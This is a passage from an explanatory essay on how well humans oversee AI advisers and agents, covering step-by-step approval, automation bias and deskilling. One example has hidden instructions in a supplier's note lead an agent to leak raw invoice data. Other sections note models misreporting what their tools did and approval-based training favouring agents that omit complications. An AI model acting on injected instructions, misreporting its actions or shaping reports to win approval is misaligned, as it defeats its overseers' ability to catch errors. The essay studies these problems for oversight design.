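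The programmer is worse off if she has forgotten what is in the large folder. She can still look inside, but the recommendation gives her no particular reason to. Restricting the system to recommendations therefore works best at stopping harmful plans when the person approving them knows something the system does not and the display gives her a chance to use it. If she knows no more than the system about what a plan will do, requiring her approval does little except delay the plan.

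Better planning does not necessarily solve this problem. A system that searches more thoroughly will find more effective ways to free disk space, including some that the programmer would never have considered. If its score still leaves out the database, the extra ability may make the plan more harmful and harder to understand. More ability helps only if the system also gets better at working out what the programmer values, or at explaining what she would lose by following its plan.

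### Harm that no single step contains

Approving steps one at a time creates another problem, because each step can look harmless while the sequence does damage. Suppose the agent first asks a programmer to let it copy the database to a backup folder. It then asks to delete the original, which seems safe because a copy exists. An hour later, it asks to delete some old backups, which seems safe because she assumes the original is still there. She approves, and the only remaining copy of the database is deleted.

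She could have caught this by remembering the second request when she saw the third. Reading the approval prompt more carefully would not have helped, because a prompt usually shows only the next action and leaves out the fact that makes that action dangerous.

Hossain and colleagues designed their approval experiment around such cases. In one example, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file. The agent later asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient, the agent is allowed to send files, and the file has an ordinary name. The request is forbidden only because of what the agent put into the file several steps earlier.

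The researchers also tested two versions between the short prompt and the fuller one that explained the action's consequences. The first added the exact details of the action to the short prompt. The second also showed the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done, which gave volunteers the same facts as the fuller prompt but left them to connect those facts themselves. Volunteers approved fewer harmful requests with each addition, and most of the improvement came from giving them the missing facts.

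Connecting the facts for the volunteers may have helped further, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. It made no difference when the violation depended on a chain of several steps. Volunteers approved seven of 30 such requests both with the log and with the fuller prompt, missing nearly a quarter even though all the necessary evidence was on the screen.

An automated check in the same paper gives clearer evidence that the history matters. The program recorded which files the agent had used to make each new file, so it could flag a harmless-looking report that contained restricted data. It detected 69 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps. When the researchers removed its record of those steps, it detected only 16. The drop can only have come from the missing information, because a program does not get bored or trust the agent too much.

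Such failures do not seem rare. *SABER* (2026), a test of programming agents working on software projects, measured how often harm came from a series of individually plausible actions. The rate averaged 21.0% across models and ranged from 5.7% to 37.6%. The scenarios were designed to study unsafe behaviour, so everyday rates are probably lower.

A recommend-only system has an advantage if it presents the whole plan at once, because the programmer can see that the steps together delete both copies of her database. This works when the plan is short and complete before anyone starts. But agents often choose each step after seeing the result of the last, so there may be no complete plan to read. A person who carries out advice step by step then has the same difficulty as one who approves requests step by step, although doing the work herself may help her remember what she has already done.

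### Harm from many people following similar advice

Sometimes advice is good for each person who follows it but harmful when many people do. Karnofsky's route planner is an example. Suppose 2,000 drivers want to cross a town. The main road always takes 30 minutes. A side street takes 20 minutes, plus one minute for every 100 cars that use it.

A planner whose only data is that the side street is empty will recommend it to everyone. If all 2,000 drivers follow the advice, the trip takes each of them 40 minutes, longer than the main road would have. If the planner uses live traffic data, it will stop recommending the side street once 1,000 cars are using it, when both routes take 30 minutes. Drivers then neither lose nor gain time, but the people who live on the side street have 1,000 cars passing their homes.

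Every driver in this example was free to refuse the route, but none had a good reason to. The harm to the residents does not appear in any single recommendation, and one driver who stays on the main road barely reduces it. Giving each driver the final decision would reduce the harm only if enough of them ignored the advice or followed it in different ways, which would also make the planner less useful to them.

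Text written by AI systems may create a similar problem, even if people read and approve every piece before publishing it. Kasneci and Kasneci warn that as such text accumulates, developers may train future models on it, and those models may gradually lose rare but important information. They note that how serious this becomes depends on whether developers keep access to fresh material from people. Their article is a perspective piece and doesn't measure the effect, but the reasoning is plausible and applies to systems that only produce text.

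Reducing these harms requires changing the advice itself or setting rules for everyone who uses it. A route planner that penalized routes for disturbing residents would send fewer cars down the side street, whether it advised human drivers or steered the cars itself.

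## Are unfamiliar situations handled better when a person takes the decision?

Restricting an AI system's power to act does not improve its judgment in unfamiliar situations. A person who takes the decision instead may do better, because she can notice that something is unusual or find out something the system does not know. But she may miss the warning signs, and if the system normally does the work, she may be out of practice when it fails.

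### Why a system that only advises still goes wrong

Suppose a clean-up tool estimates the probability p that a folder is disposable from d, the number of days since anyone last opened it:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(d − 90)/30))

On the computers used to train the tool, no folder had gone unopened for more than 180 days, and folders unopened for nearly that long were almost always junk. The formula gives a folder unopened for 180 days a 95% chance of being disposable. The programmer opens her tax records folder once a year. After 360 days, the formula gives that folder a 99.99% chance of being disposable, which is higher than for any folder in the training data, even though none of those had gone unopened for so long.

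Restricting an AI system to recommendations, as is common in medicine, does not prevent errors in unfamiliar situations. *Will AI Replace Physicians in the Near Future?*, a 2026 review, explains that a model trained on scans from one large cancer centre may fail in a community hospital with different scanners, imaging settings and patients. The model may miss a type of lesion that was not in its training data, and if it has to give an answer, that answer may be wrong.

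Advice can also become less reliable just because a disease is rarer in the new place. *Medical image pretraining-based transfer learning for generalizable and robust diagnosis*, published in 2026, tested a research model that separates benign bone tumours from more serious ones on X-rays. At the specialist centre where the model was developed, 63.3% of the tumours in the data were serious, and 82.8% of the tumours it flagged as serious really were. In an outside set of X-rays, only 23.3% were serious, and 40.8% of its flags were right. The published figures imply that about 80% of the flags in the outside set would have been right if serious tumours had been as common there, so nearly all of the drop came from their rarity. A radiologist who had learned to trust the flags at the specialist centre would need to know this before using the model elsewhere.

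*Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a 2025 review, found that false alarms were the more common problem when imaging models moved to new settings. Specificity, the share of healthy patients a model correctly clears, fell by up to 24%. Sensitivity, the share of sick patients it detects, stayed above 85% in most of the tests. Developers have made some models more robust by training them on images from several hospitals and on artificial images. For one model, this raised the chance that it would score a random sick patient above a random healthy one from 83.6% to 93.3% on outside data. This kind of training reduces the system's own error rate, so it helps whether or not a person has the final say.

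### When a person knows more than the model

As with harmful plans, a person can help most when she has information the model lacks. For example, a doctor can ask a patient about an earlier illness that does not show up on the scan.

Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, tested whether people would be better at correcting a model on cases unlike its training data. They trained two simple models on defendants in their mid-twenties and older, then used younger defendants as the unfamiliar cases. One model predicted whether defendants would break the terms of release before trial, and the other whether they would reoffend within two years. They trained a third model to predict people's professions from longer online biographies, then used shorter ones as the unfamiliar cases.

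Each task had 1,296 participants, recruited online, who each judged ten familiar and ten unfamiliar cases. Only some participants saw the model's predictions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when people and models worked separately.

| Task | People, familiar cases | Model, familiar cases | People, unfamiliar cases | Model, unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release before trial | 60.9 | 68.4 | 55.9 | 55.0 |
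| Reoffending | 60.0 | 65.5 | 54.5 | 56.1 |
| Profession | 63.5 | 84.1 | 68.4 | 76.6 |

On familiar cases, people with the model's help did worse than the model alone in all three tasks. The gap narrowed on unfamiliar cases, and in the two tasks about defendants, people with help did about as well as the model, but never significantly better. The gap narrowed in those two tasks mainly because the model got worse. People's unaided accuracy also fell by about five percentage points when they judged younger defendants.

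Participants were less likely to agree with the model's wrong predictions about younger defendants than about older ones, possibly because they noticed its mistakes. But in the pretrial task, overall agreement was also lower for younger defendants among participants who never saw the predictions. Part of the difference must therefore have come from people and the model judging younger defendants differently.

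The experiment was a weak test of the argument that a person can use information the model lacks, because participants saw the same facts about each defendant as the model did. A judge who has read the whole case file might do better. Letting some participants change a defendant's details and watch the prediction change did not improve their accuracy. In an exploratory analysis, these participants were more likely to focus on age and race, and made more mistakes when they disagreed with the model.

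Professional training does not guarantee better decisions on data that are new to the model. *External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception* tested a model that looks for a bowel condition on children's X-rays, using images from outside the model's original data. The model detected 81.7% of cases, while three radiologists detected 49.7% by themselves and 47.6% with its help. With the model's help, the radiologists correctly cleared 93% of children without the condition, up from 77.1%. Three readers are too few to show how radiologists in general would behave, but these three, who had the final say, did not use many of the model's correct detections.

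It is hard to predict whether a person or an AI will do better on a new kind of case. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) fitted a formula for combining human and AI judgements on some topics, then tested it on topics left out of the fitting. The combination got no worse on some of the new topics and improved on one, but the relationship between human and AI judgements changed in ways that were hard to anticipate. A company that measures its overseers' miss rate on ordinary cases therefore can't assume the rate will be the same on unusual ones.

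### Noticing that the advice has become unreliable

The programmer can use what she knows only if she has a reason to question the system. An experiment with chess advice shows what can happen when a reliable system suddenly becomes unreliable. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) reanalysed it together with four other studies. For each of 30 positions, participants chose a move, saw the AI's advice and then made a final choice. In one group, the advice was right 80% of the time for the first 20 positions and 20% of the time for the last 10.

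In the ten positions before the advice got worse, 69.6% of the final moves were good. This fell to 20.8% in the next five positions and recovered to 32.8% in the last five. The moves people chose before seeing the advice showed no comparable drop, so the bad advice caused most of the decline. Of the 48 participants who had done well enough beforehand for their recovery to be measured, only 8.3% got back to at least 90% of their earlier performance. The experimenters changed the quality of the advice and not the kind of chess position, but for the player the effect resembles distribution shift, because the system keeps giving advice as before and more of it is wrong.

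Liu's reanalysis also suggests that knowing the subject offers some protection against wrong AI advice. When the advice was wrong, non-experts judging art fell from 51.2% accuracy before they saw it to 34.0% after. Dermatology professionals judging skin conditions, who had 15.5 years of experience on average, fell from 51.0% to 43.9%. The tasks differed, so experience may not explain the whole gap. But when the professionals started with a wrong answer and the AI was right, they switched to its answer only about 10% of the time, compared with about 31% for the non-experts.

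People adjust how much they rely on advice more easily if they find out whether it was right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports four experiments on repeated conversations with an AI adviser. Participants adjusted their reliance on it only when the experimenters told them the correct answers. Without that feedback, an adviser that had been wrong every time was as persuasive as one that had always been right. In many real situations, nobody provides the correct answer. If the programmer deletes a database she uses every day, she will soon find out, but if she deletes her tax records, she may not notice until the following spring.

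When people do notice errors, they may become too suspicious of the AI. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023), participants bet money on whether an AI system's answers were correct. After the system gave several wrong answers with high confidence, they placed smaller bets on it, and their lower trust kept hurting the joint results even after its confidence became reliable again. Failures on unfamiliar cases can therefore lead people to wrongly override the system more often on familiar ones.

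### Bainbridge's irony

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers automate the cases they know how to handle and leave the rest to a human operator. The operator then has to deal with the hardest cases without the practice that the easier ones used to provide. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise her argument, the more an automated system can do, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it matters most.

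Suppose the programmer used to do 1,000 clean-up jobs a year, of which 980 were easy and 20 were hard. She failed at 1% of the easy jobs and 20% of the hard ones, or about 14 jobs a year. An agent now does the easy jobs and passes the hard ones to her. Her failure rate rises from 1.4% to 20%, even if she is as skilled as before, because she now does only hard jobs.

If lack of practice then raises her error rate on hard jobs to 30%, she will get six wrong instead of four. But if the agent gets only 0.5% of the easy jobs wrong, total failures still fall from about 14 to 11. Bainbridge's irony can therefore be real even when automation makes the work safer overall. Automation could make the work less safe only if the extra failures on hard jobs outnumbered those the agent prevented on easy ones, or if mistakes on hard jobs did the most damage.

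This example also assumes the agent can identify hard jobs. If the agent classifies an unfamiliar folder as easy, it won't pass the job to her.

### Taking over from a machine

The problem is worst under supervised operation, where the person has little time to intervene. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) describe accidents in driving, aviation and air defence in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They chose these cases to illustrate what can go wrong, so the cases do not show how often people fail to take over successfully.

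On 1 June 2009, ice on parts of Air France Flight 447 caused inconsistent speed readings, and the autopilot shut off. The crew's responses put the plane into a stall, a loss of lift that the aircraft's automation normally prevents, and it crashed into the Atlantic. The crew had a stall warning, but so many other alerts came with it that they had great difficulty recognising what was happening. After the accident, some analysts worried that Airbus's automatic protections had made pilots too dependent and eroded their skills. We cannot tell from one crash how much of the failure came from lack of practice and how much from the confusing alerts. Kahn and colleagues note that automation has made flying much safer overall.

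The Air France crew at least knew that the autopilot had stopped. In the first fatal US crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, the system failed to distinguish a white trailer from the bright sky, so it could not warn the driver about it. The driver had ignored several alerts, but those were about keeping his hands on the wheel. He could have avoided the trailer only by watching the road himself while the car appeared to be driving well.

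Staying attentive is difficult, even for someone who knows the system's limits. A few weeks before the crash, Tesla's then president, Jon McNeill, tested Autopilot and wrote in an email that he had driven past exits because he was absorbed in emails and calls. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration later found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by the driver appeared to play a role, and concluded that Autopilot's design did not do enough to keep drivers engaged. In December 2023, Tesla recalled two million vehicles for a software update that added more prominent alerts and further checks on drivers. Four months later, the regulator opened a new investigation that also covered the update. The crash count does not measure how often drivers intervened in time.

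A situation can also become unfamiliar to a person because the system has changed. Boeing added software called MCAS to its 737 Max aircraft to help prevent stalls. Pilots could override it, but Boeing had not properly explained the change to them. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing's safety assessment had relied on pilots responding to the software in a certain way, and US investigators found that the pilots of the two aircraft had not done so.

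People overseeing an air-defence system can fail by trusting it too much or by misreading it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot system misidentified coalition aircraft, and three people died. In some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, the system was in a mode that required human approval, and an operator confirmed the wrong target. A later review found that Patriot's operating rules, displays and software did not suit the mission. Critics also faulted the training for emphasising routine drills over judgement. The operators could have refused to fire, but they had little practice in deciding when to refuse.

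The Navy's AEGIS system performed similar functions, but the Navy trained its crews to rely more on their own judgement. In 1988, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people, after reporting it as a descending military aircraft. AEGIS had correctly identified it as a civilian aircraft that was climbing. The crew were fighting Iranian ships at the time and had received warnings of an attack.

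### Do people lose the skills they need?

After an accident, it is hard to distinguish a loss of skill from the effects of stress or confusing controls. Doctors who use AI only some of the time provide a better test, because researchers can compare their unaided work before and after they start using it.

The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI systems can mark possible growths on the screen while the doctor looks. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, reports that they compared colonoscopies performed without AI, 795 in the three months before it was introduced and 648 in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of the earlier colonoscopies and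 22.4% of the later ones. The data are compatible with a fall of anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the size of the decline is considerably uncertain.

*Augmentation or erosion?* calls this an early signal because the study did not assign doctors or patients at random. The later patients may have been less likely to have adenomas, or something else may have changed during those months. *Artificial intelligence in advanced endoscopic imaging*, another 2026 review, notes that detection fell even though the mix of patients and procedures would normally have favoured a higher rate. A difference in patients is therefore a less likely explanation, although the researchers could adjust only for characteristics they had recorded.

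*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and found no clear loss of skill. Differences in design may explain why its results differ from those of other research.

| | Budzyń and colleagues, Poland | Pedersen and colleagues, Norway |
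|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 experienced | 6 experienced, 7 less experienced |
| Colonoscopies without AI | 1,443 | 3,274 |
| When the later ones took place | While doctors used AI for other patients | After the AI had been removed |
| What counted as a detection | At least one adenoma | At least one growth of 5 mm or more |
| Detection rate, before and after | 28.4%, then 22.4% | Experienced: 28.3%, then 27.2%; less experienced: 31.9%, then 36.3% |

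Pedersen and colleagues suggest that doctors may search less well while they regularly use AI, then recover after the AI is removed. An earlier study by Troya and colleagues found that doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when they used such a system, which may help explain the decline. A habit of looking around less could carry over to examinations without AI, and would probably be easier to reverse than a true loss of skill.

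But the Norwegian results don't rule out a loss of skill. The experienced doctors found no more growths with AI than without it, so they may have relied on it too little to lose any skill. The less experienced doctors kept gaining general experience during the study, which could have hidden a decline, and three of them performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase. Six of the 13 doctors had a lower detection rate at the end than at the start, five had a higher one, and two had about the same rate.

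Pedersen and colleagues raise a similar problem with a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, which found that after a hospital introduced AI, detection without it did not decline. Doctors may improve for other reasons over three years. The evidence so far supports some concern about doctors who switch between working with and without AI, but it does not show that AI causes lasting loss of skill.

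These figures measure how well doctors find growths without AI help, which matters most if the AI breaks down or is unavailable. They don't measure how often doctors overseeing an AI fail to catch its mistakes. A doctor whose own search has become less thorough will probably also catch fewer of the growths that the AI misses, but measuring that would require examinations in which the AI was running and made mistakes.

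### Will people adapt?

In "AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop", Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. Someone who supervises an agent has fewer reasons to look for evidence or work through a problem herself, so she gets out of practice at both. When the agent produces more than she can review, she also starts to take shortcuts, such as assuming the agent will follow its plan. They cite research in which experienced developers took such shortcuts, and note that experts rely too heavily on AI especially when working slightly outside their own field, for example in an unfamiliar programming language.

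*The oversight paradox*, a July 2026 opinion article from the World Economic Forum, describes a lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI instead of writing them, and raises the question of when the lawyer would stop noticing that something important was missing. The article includes no measurements of this, but the example shows why the problem could affect recommend-only systems as well as agents, since the lawyer makes every decision but still gets less practice at drafting.

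Mitchell and colleagues add that poor oversight could make future systems harder to oversee, though they do not measure this effect. Developers often use people's approvals to judge or train their systems. Suppose the tired programmer approves requests with short, confident summaries and hesitates over those that mention complications. If the developer treats her approvals as signs of good work, training will favour agents that leave the complications out. She then has even less reason to look closely, and her next approvals are even less informative. This could happen without anyone intending to weaken oversight.

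Another objection is that people will adapt to AI agents, as they learned to judge the results of search engines and autocomplete. On this view, the current problems are modest and temporary, and designing around them would be a mistake.

They reply first that users of a search engine judge the pages it returns, while users of an agent authorise actions, often as part of a long plan already under way. This is a good reason to doubt the comparison for agents, but a weaker one for recommend-only systems, which are more like search engines.

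They also cite growing numbers of people who report trouble concentrating or thinking critically when they use AI, and a study that found weaker connectivity between brain regions in people who wrote essays with a language model. These findings are less persuasive. The reports show that people have difficulty now, which the objection already accepts. The weaker connectivity may mean only that the writers did less of the work, and it does not show that they would miss an error later.

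Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents are changing too fast for people to keep up. They cite research in which improving a model's reasoning also made it more likely to invent tools or misreport what its tools had done. An overseer who has learned one agent's weaknesses may therefore have to start again with the next version.

The chess experiment partly supports the objection, because players began to recover within ten positions of the advice getting worse. But they were still making fewer than half as many good moves as before, and the experiments on persuasive advisers suggest that people may not adapt at all unless they learn the right answers. Overseers are therefore likely to adapt better when mistakes come to light sooner. If the programmer approves the deletion of a database she uses every day, she will be more careful next time, but if she approves code with a hidden security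 flaw, she may go on trusting the agent for months, and the developer may count her approval as a success.

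## Why do people accept wrong outputs from a system that is usually right?

An overseer makes an error of omission when she fails to stop a system's mistake because it gave no warning, and an error of commission when she follows a wrong instruction from it. Suppose the clean-up agent puts a warning beside every deletion it classes as risky. If the programmer approves deleting the database folder because it has no warning, she makes an error of omission. If she deletes the folder on the agent's instruction, although the screen shows that its contents changed this morning, she makes an error of commission. Both errors are forms of automation bias if evidence available to her contradicted the system.

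### The first comparison with and without an aid

In the founding experiment, *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), 80 students flew a simple simulated aircraft. Each student used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half of the students had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters told them that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map were always right.

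The aid handled 88 of the 100 events in a session correctly, failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction at six. The averages below come from a report to NASA by Skitka, in *Automation*.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, of the 6 events the aid did not announce | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | No instructions to follow |
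| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The first row is strong evidence that having an aid causes omission errors, because both groups faced the same six events with the same gauges. Interviewed for Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), Skitka attributed the result partly to people's liking for shortcuts. The article also mentions "social loafing", the tendency to make less effort on a shared task, which seems to occur even when the teammate is a computer.

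Over the whole session, students made about 11 errors in 100 with the aid and about 16 without it (last row of the table). The aid prevented about 11 errors at the events it handled correctly and added about six at the events where it failed. Skitka and colleagues wrote that participants without the aid outperformed those with it, but this is true only of the events where the aid failed.

The aid's error rate, e, was 12%. Students let through 53% of its errors and responded wrongly to 5.6% of the events it handled correctly, so they failed on 11.3% of events overall. If they had always obeyed the aid, they would have failed on 12%, so having infallible gauges helped them very little.

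Aviation Today describes simulated flights in which professional pilots also followed a wrong message. During preparation, experimenters reminded the pilots of five other signs of an engine fire. The alerting system later gave a false fire warning, and nearly all of the pilots shut down the engine. On a questionnaire afterwards, the pilots answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. Some may have been giving the textbook answer, but their actions did not match it.

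### Attention and rare errors

The most influential explanation of these errors is divided attention. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed experiments on automation bias and complacency (poor monitoring of an automated system). They found that complacency occurs when people do several tasks at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. Skitka's students were in this position because the joystick task never stopped.

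Someone with too much to watch has to neglect something, and the obvious choice is the task that a machine appears to be handling. Because the machine is usually right, neglecting that task usually does no harm, so the person gets little warning that she is checking too seldom until an error has got through.

Inattention can make a check fail in more than one way. The programmer might never look up when the folder last changed. She might read the date without taking it in, or notice it and assume that the agent has allowed for it. Putting the date in the approval request would help only in the first case.

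This may be why simple reminders have had little effect. In a second experiment, Skitka tested 48 students working alone and 48 pairs. On average, they missed 1.85 of six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions. Working in pairs did not reduce either kind of error, nor did telling students that they must verify every instruction or displaying the word "Verify" beside each one.

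One kind of training, which taught students about automation bias beforehand, did help. Those students followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 among students told only that they could check. But the training did not reduce omission errors, in which students missed events the system had not announced. Even a forewarned person has no prompt to look at the gauges when an event is unannounced, whereas a wrong instruction gives her something to check.

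Rare errors are also harder to catch, because people are worse at finding things they seldom see. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered images. People missed about 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but about 30% when only one image in a hundred did, partly because they stopped searching sooner. They had no automated aid, so trust in a machine cannot explain the difference.

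The total number of misses still fell when tools were rarer. In 1,000 images, people would miss about 35 of 500 tools when tools were common, but only three of ten when they were rare. If overseers behave in the same way, they will miss a larger share of a more accurate system's errors, but fewer errors will get through. The comparison is only a rough guide, because approving an agent's plan involves more than spotting an object.

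An aid can also make it rare for its user to have to spot an event. In Skitka's study, students without the aid had to spot every gauge event themselves, so they were always looking for the next one. Students with the aid had to spot only the few events it did not announce, which may be one reason they missed 41% of those events.

How often people accept wrong outputs depends on the pattern of a system's errors as well as their number. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with an aid that is consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. An aid that sometimes performs badly may keep its users alert.

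### When is it reasonable to follow the system?

An overseer can accept a wrong output without being biased. If the system is more accurate than she is, she will make fewer mistakes by following it than by following her own judgement, even though she will then accept its errors too.

Suppose the agent correctly judges whether a folder is junk 95% of the time, the programmer judging by herself does so 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. The agent will be right and the programmer wrong in 0.95 × 0.2 = 19% of cases, and the reverse will be true in 0.05 × 0.8 = 4%. When they disagree, the agent is therefore right 19 times out of 23, or about 83% of the time. If the programmer knows only that they disagree, she should follow the agent.

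The answer changes if the programmer has unusually good evidence about a particular folder. Suppose she has opened it, seen her own database and can now judge it with 99% accuracy. She will be right and the agent wrong in 4.95% of such cases, and the reverse will happen in 0.95%. She should then trust herself, because she will be right in about five out of six disagreements.

Checking also takes time. If losing the database would set the programmer back ten hours and the agent is wrong about one folder in 100, a check that always finds the error saves six minutes on average. If the check takes ten minutes, the programmer is better off skipping it. If the agent is wrong about five folders in 100, the same check saves 30 minutes on average and is worth making. People may therefore check reliable systems less often because each check saves less time on average.

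This defence is weaker when someone else bears the loss. A doctor who skips a check saves her own time but puts the patient at risk, so the amount of checking that suits her may be too little for the patient.

To demonstrate bias, an experiment must show that people had better evidence than the system's advice and could easily have used it. It must also show that the advice caused their mistake, because they might have made the same one without it.

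Skitka's first experiment meets most of these requirements. The students knew the gauges were infallible, and the group without the aid showed that the six unannounced events were easy to notice. The students with the aid underestimated it, guessing on average that it announced about 81% of events when it actually announced 94%.

The students with the aid did no better at the joystick task than the others, which weakens the case that their omission errors were a reasonable way to save attention for that task. The commission errors are harder to defend. When the aid wrongly reported that a gauge was in its red zone, the student knew exactly where to look and could have seen the mistake at a glance.

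### Cadets and the public

Experiments can also record people's answers before they see the advice, as the chess study did. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin did this in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the results with those of 702 young people from nine countries who had attended university and took the same test in 2022.

Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country or an adversary. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the recommendation was right. In the easier rounds, participants could check the recommendation by comparing the aircraft with a guide.

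In those rounds, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the public. These percentages understate the risk because they include rounds in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjustment for differences such as age and knowledge of AI. These rates are still lower than the miss rate m because they count only people who changed their answer. They leave out people whose first answer already matched the AI's wrong one, who also let the error through.

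The study also reports that cadets and the public rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44.4% and 45.1% of the easier rounds with AI advice. But people counted as following advice only if they switched to it, so these figures appear to include people who were right from the start and kept their answer. That makes them poor evidence of how much either group distrusted the AI.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin suggest that military education and experience with AI made the cadets less likely to follow wrong advice, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets were also better at the task, identifying 77% of aircraft correctly in practice rounds. The public identified 52%, barely better than guessing. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice, especially from a system that has supposedly been tested extensively. The cadets were still less likely to follow wrong advice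 after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but the researchers could not rule out the effects of other differences, including the three years between the surveys.

The cadets' behaviour fits reasonable reliance in one respect. They changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was described as extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was described as still being tested. The description made almost no difference to the public, who switched in 11.7% and 11.4% of rounds.

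Both groups followed the AI and the human analyst at similar rates. The cadets switched in 6.5% of rounds with AI advice and 6.1% of rounds with human advice, a difference small enough to be due to chance. At least on this task, people may have accepted wrong advice because it was advice, rather than because it came from a machine.

### Errors that people don't know how to recognise

Some errors get through because the overseer lacks the knowledge to spot them. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves to control the errors. Each person saw ten tables. The results cover the last seven, four of which had wrong figures.

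Participants caught 82% of slips such as confused digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. They caught only 31% of errors that they could spot only by understanding the rules about which emissions to count.

Responses to one of the tables suggest that excessive trust in AI does not explain the 31%. The figure presented as the AI's was right, although recognising this required knowing two different ways to report emissions from purchased electricity. Only 21% of participants judged it correctly, so most of them rejected a right answer. If they had trusted the AI blindly, they would have accepted it. Nobody did the task without AI suggestions, so the experiment cannot show how many errors the suggestions caused.

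Trust seemed to play some part. About 1,230 participants had answered questions about their attitudes to AI at least a week earlier, and those with more favourable views accepted more wrong figures. The sceptics were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. Their suspicion helped because more than half of the figures were wrong. With a system that was wrong only 1% of the time, rejecting more correct figures could easily do more harm than catching more errors would prevent.

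Beck and colleagues also showed some participants three wrong figures at the start and others three right ones, but this made no meaningful difference to how they judged the rest. Participants may not have realised that the early figures were wrong. A bonus of 75 pence for the most accurate 10% did not improve accuracy.

The third change required participants to supply the right figure whenever they reported an error. They accepted more wrong figures but rejected fewer correct ones, so their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for people who only had to mark a figure as wrong. Extra work can therefore discourage people from correcting a system even when it doesn't lower their overall accuracy.

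### Experts on their own tasks

Most of the people in these experiments had little reason to care about the result. Professionals doing their own jobs may be more careful. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) covers nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four of the latter tested experts on tasks that matched their work. Three studies that did find automation bias under those conditions found much weaker evidence of it than the others.

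Five of the studies that found automation bias recruited paid online workers, for example to predict whether a criminal would reoffend. Two more recruited people with relevant expertise but gave them unrealistic tasks, such as asking medical students to label articles by topic. Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that much of the reported bias could have arisen because participants had no incentive to review the advice properly.

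The pattern is suggestive, but so few studies are weak evidence. The breakdown of the nine studies adds up to ten, and a study that finds no effect may have been too small to detect one. Many of the studies that found bias also asked people to make predictions, which is harder than judging evidence they can already see. The bonus in the emissions experiment did not work, which is a reason to doubt that incentives explain everything, although 75 pence is a very small incentive compared with a professional's reputation.

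Expertise does not remove the problem. The pilots who shut down a working engine did so in a simulation of their own job. The dermatology professionals in Liu's reanalysis also became less accurate after seeing wrong advice.

People can also miss many of a system's errors when its advice has little effect on them. The endoscopists in the study of bowel growths accepted more than half of the system's errors, but they had misjudged nearly as many of the same clips before seeing its answers. Removing automation bias would have left most of those errors in place. The doctors needed better ways to recognise difficult growths, which a warning against trusting the system would not have given them.

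### How much the miss rate varies

An overseer may accept a wrong output because she is biased, is acting reasonably or cannot recognise the mistake. The reason affects what might help her, but the harm is the same. The type of error can change m greatly. In the emissions experiment, m was 18% for confused digits and 69% for misapplied rules, though the same people checked the same kind of table.

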